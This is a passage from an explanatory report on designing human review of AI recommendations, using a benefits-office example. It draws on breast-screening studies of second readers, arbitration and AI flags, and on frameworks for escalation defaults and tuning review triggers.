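A backlog can make reviews worse as well as slower. Bartolucci and Vivo calculate that when work piles up, reviewers who want to keep it moving should check fewer AI outputs and spend less time on each one they check. This result is mathematical, not observed in real reviewers, but it suggests the panel's 80% correction rate would fall as its queue lengthened.

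Some uncorrected errors will also come back as appeals. If half of the 4.4 errors that the panel sees but fails to correct each day returned to it this way, arrivals would rise from 57 to 59.2 a day, and the average time would rise from 160 minutes to ten hours. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* calls for a different decision-maker to re-examine appeals, which would also keep them out of the panel's queue.

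### Whether a second reviewer adds anything

In breast screening, a second human reader finds cancers that the first misses. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 mammograms. The first readers' decisions led to 2,928 recalls for further tests, which found 616 cancers. The second readers, who could not see those decisions, recalled another 612 women, and further tests found 82 more cancers.

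Settling disagreements is also useful. In *Cancers detected from Consensus Arbitration*, Robinson and Johnston (2024) reviewed 815 cases in which a British unit's two readers had disagreed. After consensus meetings, the unit recalled 312 of the women and found 40 cancers, about one for every 20 disputed cases.

*Implementing remote patient monitoring in lung transplant care* (El Mokahal, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) reports how often escalation changed the care of 116 Mayo Clinic patients in Minnesota who were monitored at home. The triggers were preset limits on patients' readings, not AI outputs. Nurses checked abnormal readings and escalated those that met the clinic's criteria. Of 470 escalations, 128 (27%) changed the patient's care, for example through extra tests, new treatment or an earlier appointment. The other 342 led only to continued monitoring, which may have been the right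 decision after a proper look. Of the 64 unplanned hospital admissions among patients who were sending in data, 33 had no escalation in the week before. Tighter limits might have caught some of these, but would have lowered the share of escalations that changed care.

Panels seem to treat doubts differently when they come from an AI system. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial with nearly 55,000 women, a panel of radiologists discussed mammograms that either of two radiologists or an AI system had flagged. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* gives the results:

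| | Flagged by AI alone | Flagged by one radiologist alone |
|---|---|---|
| Women the panel recalled | 4.6% | 14.2% |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 22% | 3.4% |

Multiplying the two rows gives about 10 cancers per 1,000 flags from the AI system and 5 per 1,000 from a single radiologist. So the panel was much less willing to act on the AI's flags, even though twice as many of them led to a cancer diagnosis. The panel may have demanded stronger evidence from the software, or the software may have picked up signs that people find hard to see. These results don't show how many cancers the panel dismissed, because the researchers had not yet followed up the women who were not recalled.

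Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, did have that follow-up. They took old mammograms of 45,602 women from two London centres and replaced the second reader's decision with an AI system's. Pairs of specialists then arbitrated, settling disagreements at one centre and reviewing every proposed recall at the other. Of the 136 cancers that had appeared between screenings, the first reader or the AI had flagged 32.4%, but only 8.8% were still marked for recall after arbitration. With two human readers the final figure was 5.9%, so arbitration removed most of the AI's advantage.

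The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it. They also overruled 2,307 of its 3,124 false alarms, or about 25 for every cancer they dismissed. Prejudice against software does not explain all 93 dismissals. Warren and colleagues knew where the cancer was in 84 of these women. The AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of them and only the cancer in another 24. The arbitrators knew which opinion was the AI's, but they saw no confidence score, and Warren and colleagues suggest that they may not have understood why the AI recommended a recall.

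This suggests sending the panel reasons it can check. "March payslip 60% above the average of the others" shows a reviewer where to look, unlike "possible error". The film-review experiments by Lu and colleagues also suggest that reasons would help. Second opinions made participants more sceptical of the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. Lu and colleagues suspect that participants treated disagreement as a rough sign of how good the AI was overall, rather than working out which answers were wrong. The researchers propose giving the second adviser's reasons along with the answer.

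An AI system that raises more doubts also makes more work for the panel. In the London study, arbitrations rose from 891 to 2,158 at one centre and from 2,558 to 3,125 at the other. Total reading time still fell by 36% and 44%, assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading, because the AI replaced a human reader on every scan it could process. But it was the ordinary readers who saved time, while the arbitrators, who may be different people, had more work.

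A German programme that kept both human readers and added AI as a third had no such saving. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of cases sent to the programme's consensus meeting rose from 1,403 to 2,264. The meeting found ten more cancers by discussing 861 more cases, and the share of discussed cases with cancer fell from 7.5% to 5.1%. That may well be worthwhile for cancer, but a benefits panel with 60 places a day could not handle a similar increase.

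### Hiding the first opinion

*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) examined whether second readers are more independent when they can't see the first reader's decision. The study used records of 1.1 million women from 43 English centres, some of which hid the decision. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman attending her first screening, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time if the decision was visible and 69.8% if it was hidden. Hiding the decision made no difference when the first reader had seen nothing suspicious.

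The extra agreement matters because cases usually went to arbitration only if the two readers disagreed, so a second reader who went along with a colleague's recall could remove a later check. At centres that hid the first reader's decision from the second, 22.1% of recalled women had cancer, compared with 20.6% at other centres, and the number of cancers found did not clearly differ. The centres chose their own practice, and first readers also recalled fewer women at centres that hid their decisions, so other differences between centres may explain part of the result. Cooper and colleagues cite a Dutch study, in a programme without arbitration, in which readers found 83% of cancers when the first opinion was hidden and 76% when it was not, but hiding it was also associated with more biopsies of harmless tissue.

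Seniority also affects independence. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) found that second readers in north-east Scotland were more likely to agree with a more experienced first reader. The study had only 11 readers and found no measurable effect on recalls or cancers detected. Still, if two members of the benefits panel discuss a claim, it would be sensible for the junior one to speak first.

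*DOCUEVAL* (2025), a tool for evaluating documents, requires reviewers to complete their own evaluation before they can open the AI's, then displays the two side by side. The benefits panel could likewise record its own income figure before seeing the recommendation or the caseworker's view.

Independent review takes longer, though. If working out the figure before seeing the first opinion adds two minutes to an eight-minute review, the panel's capacity falls from 60 claims a day to 48. The panel could still handle the 45 claims from the narrow trigger, in an average of 160 minutes each including the wait, but not the 12 more that caseworkers escalate at their discretion. An office might reasonably hide the first opinion only where a wrong decision would do the most harm.

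### What happens to the decision in the meantime

*SARC* (2026), a governance framework for AI agents, compares the expected wait for a reviewer with how long the action can still be undone without growing losses. If the wait is longer, escalation is too slow to protect anyone, and the organisation has to add reviewers, tighten the conditions for escalation, block that type of action, or treat the action as denied when nobody can answer in time.

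In the benefits office, denying the software's action would mean not sending the refusal. If the cook already receives the benefit, her payments continue, but if she is a new claimant, she gets no money, which for her is much the same as being refused.

The office can work out whether paying provisionally or holding the claim does less harm. Suppose all 57 escalated recommendations are refusals, of which 22 are wrong. Let *h* be the harm of leaving an entitled person without money for a day and *a* the harm of paying someone who is not entitled. Paying everyone provisionally does less harm when 22*h* is greater than 35*a*, or when *a* is less than about 0.63*h*. Since the office can recover some of the overpayments, that condition seems easy to meet. If the trigger escalated 50 refusals and only one was wrong, *a* would have to be less than a forty-ninth of *h*, and holding new claims for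 a day or two might be the better default.

Escalation can also do harm through delay, as the Philadelphia drug alerts showed. If waiting costs a claimant 200 euros, perhaps in late rent and bank charges, the office's threshold for escalating rises from 2.5% to (40 + 200) / (0.8 × 2,000), or 15%. If waiting costs more than 1,560 euros, escalation isn't worthwhile even when the output is certainly wrong. The caseworker should then override the recommendation at once and let the panel check her decision afterwards. A good default reduces the harm of delay, so an office that pays provisionally can escalate claims that are less doubtful than those escalated by an office that leaves people waiting without money.

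The office also needs a default for days when the panel is full. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes capping reviewers' total time, for example at 100 hours a week, and sending any cases beyond the cap down a separate path. The cap protects the quality of the reviews that take place, but people whose cases go down the other path depend entirely on how the office designs it. For AI agents, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, suggest that a surge in escalations should trigger either tighter limits on what the agent may do or a requirement for a second approver. Tighter limits would suit the benefits office if the software suddenly began misreading arrears, because caseworkers could decide those claims by hand until someone fixed it. A second approver might catch careless approvals, but would add work when reviewers had the least time.

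### Using outcomes to change the triggers

Each panel decision is also evidence of how well the trigger that sent the case works. In the home-monitoring study, 16 of the 470 escalations led the clinic to adjust the baseline from which it measured any decline in the patient's lung function. The benefits office could likewise record a fruit picker's seasonal pay pattern, so that an ordinary August payslip no longer counts as irregular but unexpected back pay still does.

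Lehnen and colleagues used their results to reconsider the AI's cut-off. The software had sent every mammogram with the top score of 10 to the consensus meeting. None of those it had flagged only for faint calcium deposits turned out to be cancer, while several cancers that looked like a mass had scored 9. If the software had left out the calcium-only scans and added those with a score of 9 and a possible mass, it would have flagged 107 cancers instead of 102. It would also have made at least 1,759 referrals instead of 1,223, or more than 100 extra discussions for each extra cancer. The researchers chose the new cut-off after seeing these results, so it might do less well on new patients.

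Feedback is harder to use when it comes only from escalated cases. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) models a system that learns from expert reviews as they are completed, with a penalty for every case that waits. The experts in the model are always right, but the benefits panel can uphold a wrong refusal. If the office counts every upheld refusal as a false alarm, it may drop a trigger that was working.

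*Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* reports that women whose mammograms were dismissed at a consensus meeting had higher odds of a later cancer than women whom both readers had cleared. That is a reason to keep watching upheld refusals. The office could ask a different reviewer to re-examine a sample of them and track which ones claimants later overturn on appeal. A low number of appeals would be weak evidence that the refusals were right, because some claimants don't know how to appeal and others fear the consequences.

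Blycha and colleagues propose that software learn from reviewers' recorded decisions. The software could add restrictions or require more approvals by itself, within set limits, but a responsible person would have to approve any change that lets more through. This rule would also suit the benefits office, because when the office drops a trigger, it stops collecting evidence about the claims that the trigger used to catch.

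Before approving such a change, that person should check how many reviews found no error. As a rule of thumb, if *n* cases contain no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3/*n*. To be fairly confident that a condition's error rate is below the 2.5% threshold, the office would need about 120 reviews without an error, or 150 if the panel overlooks one error in five.
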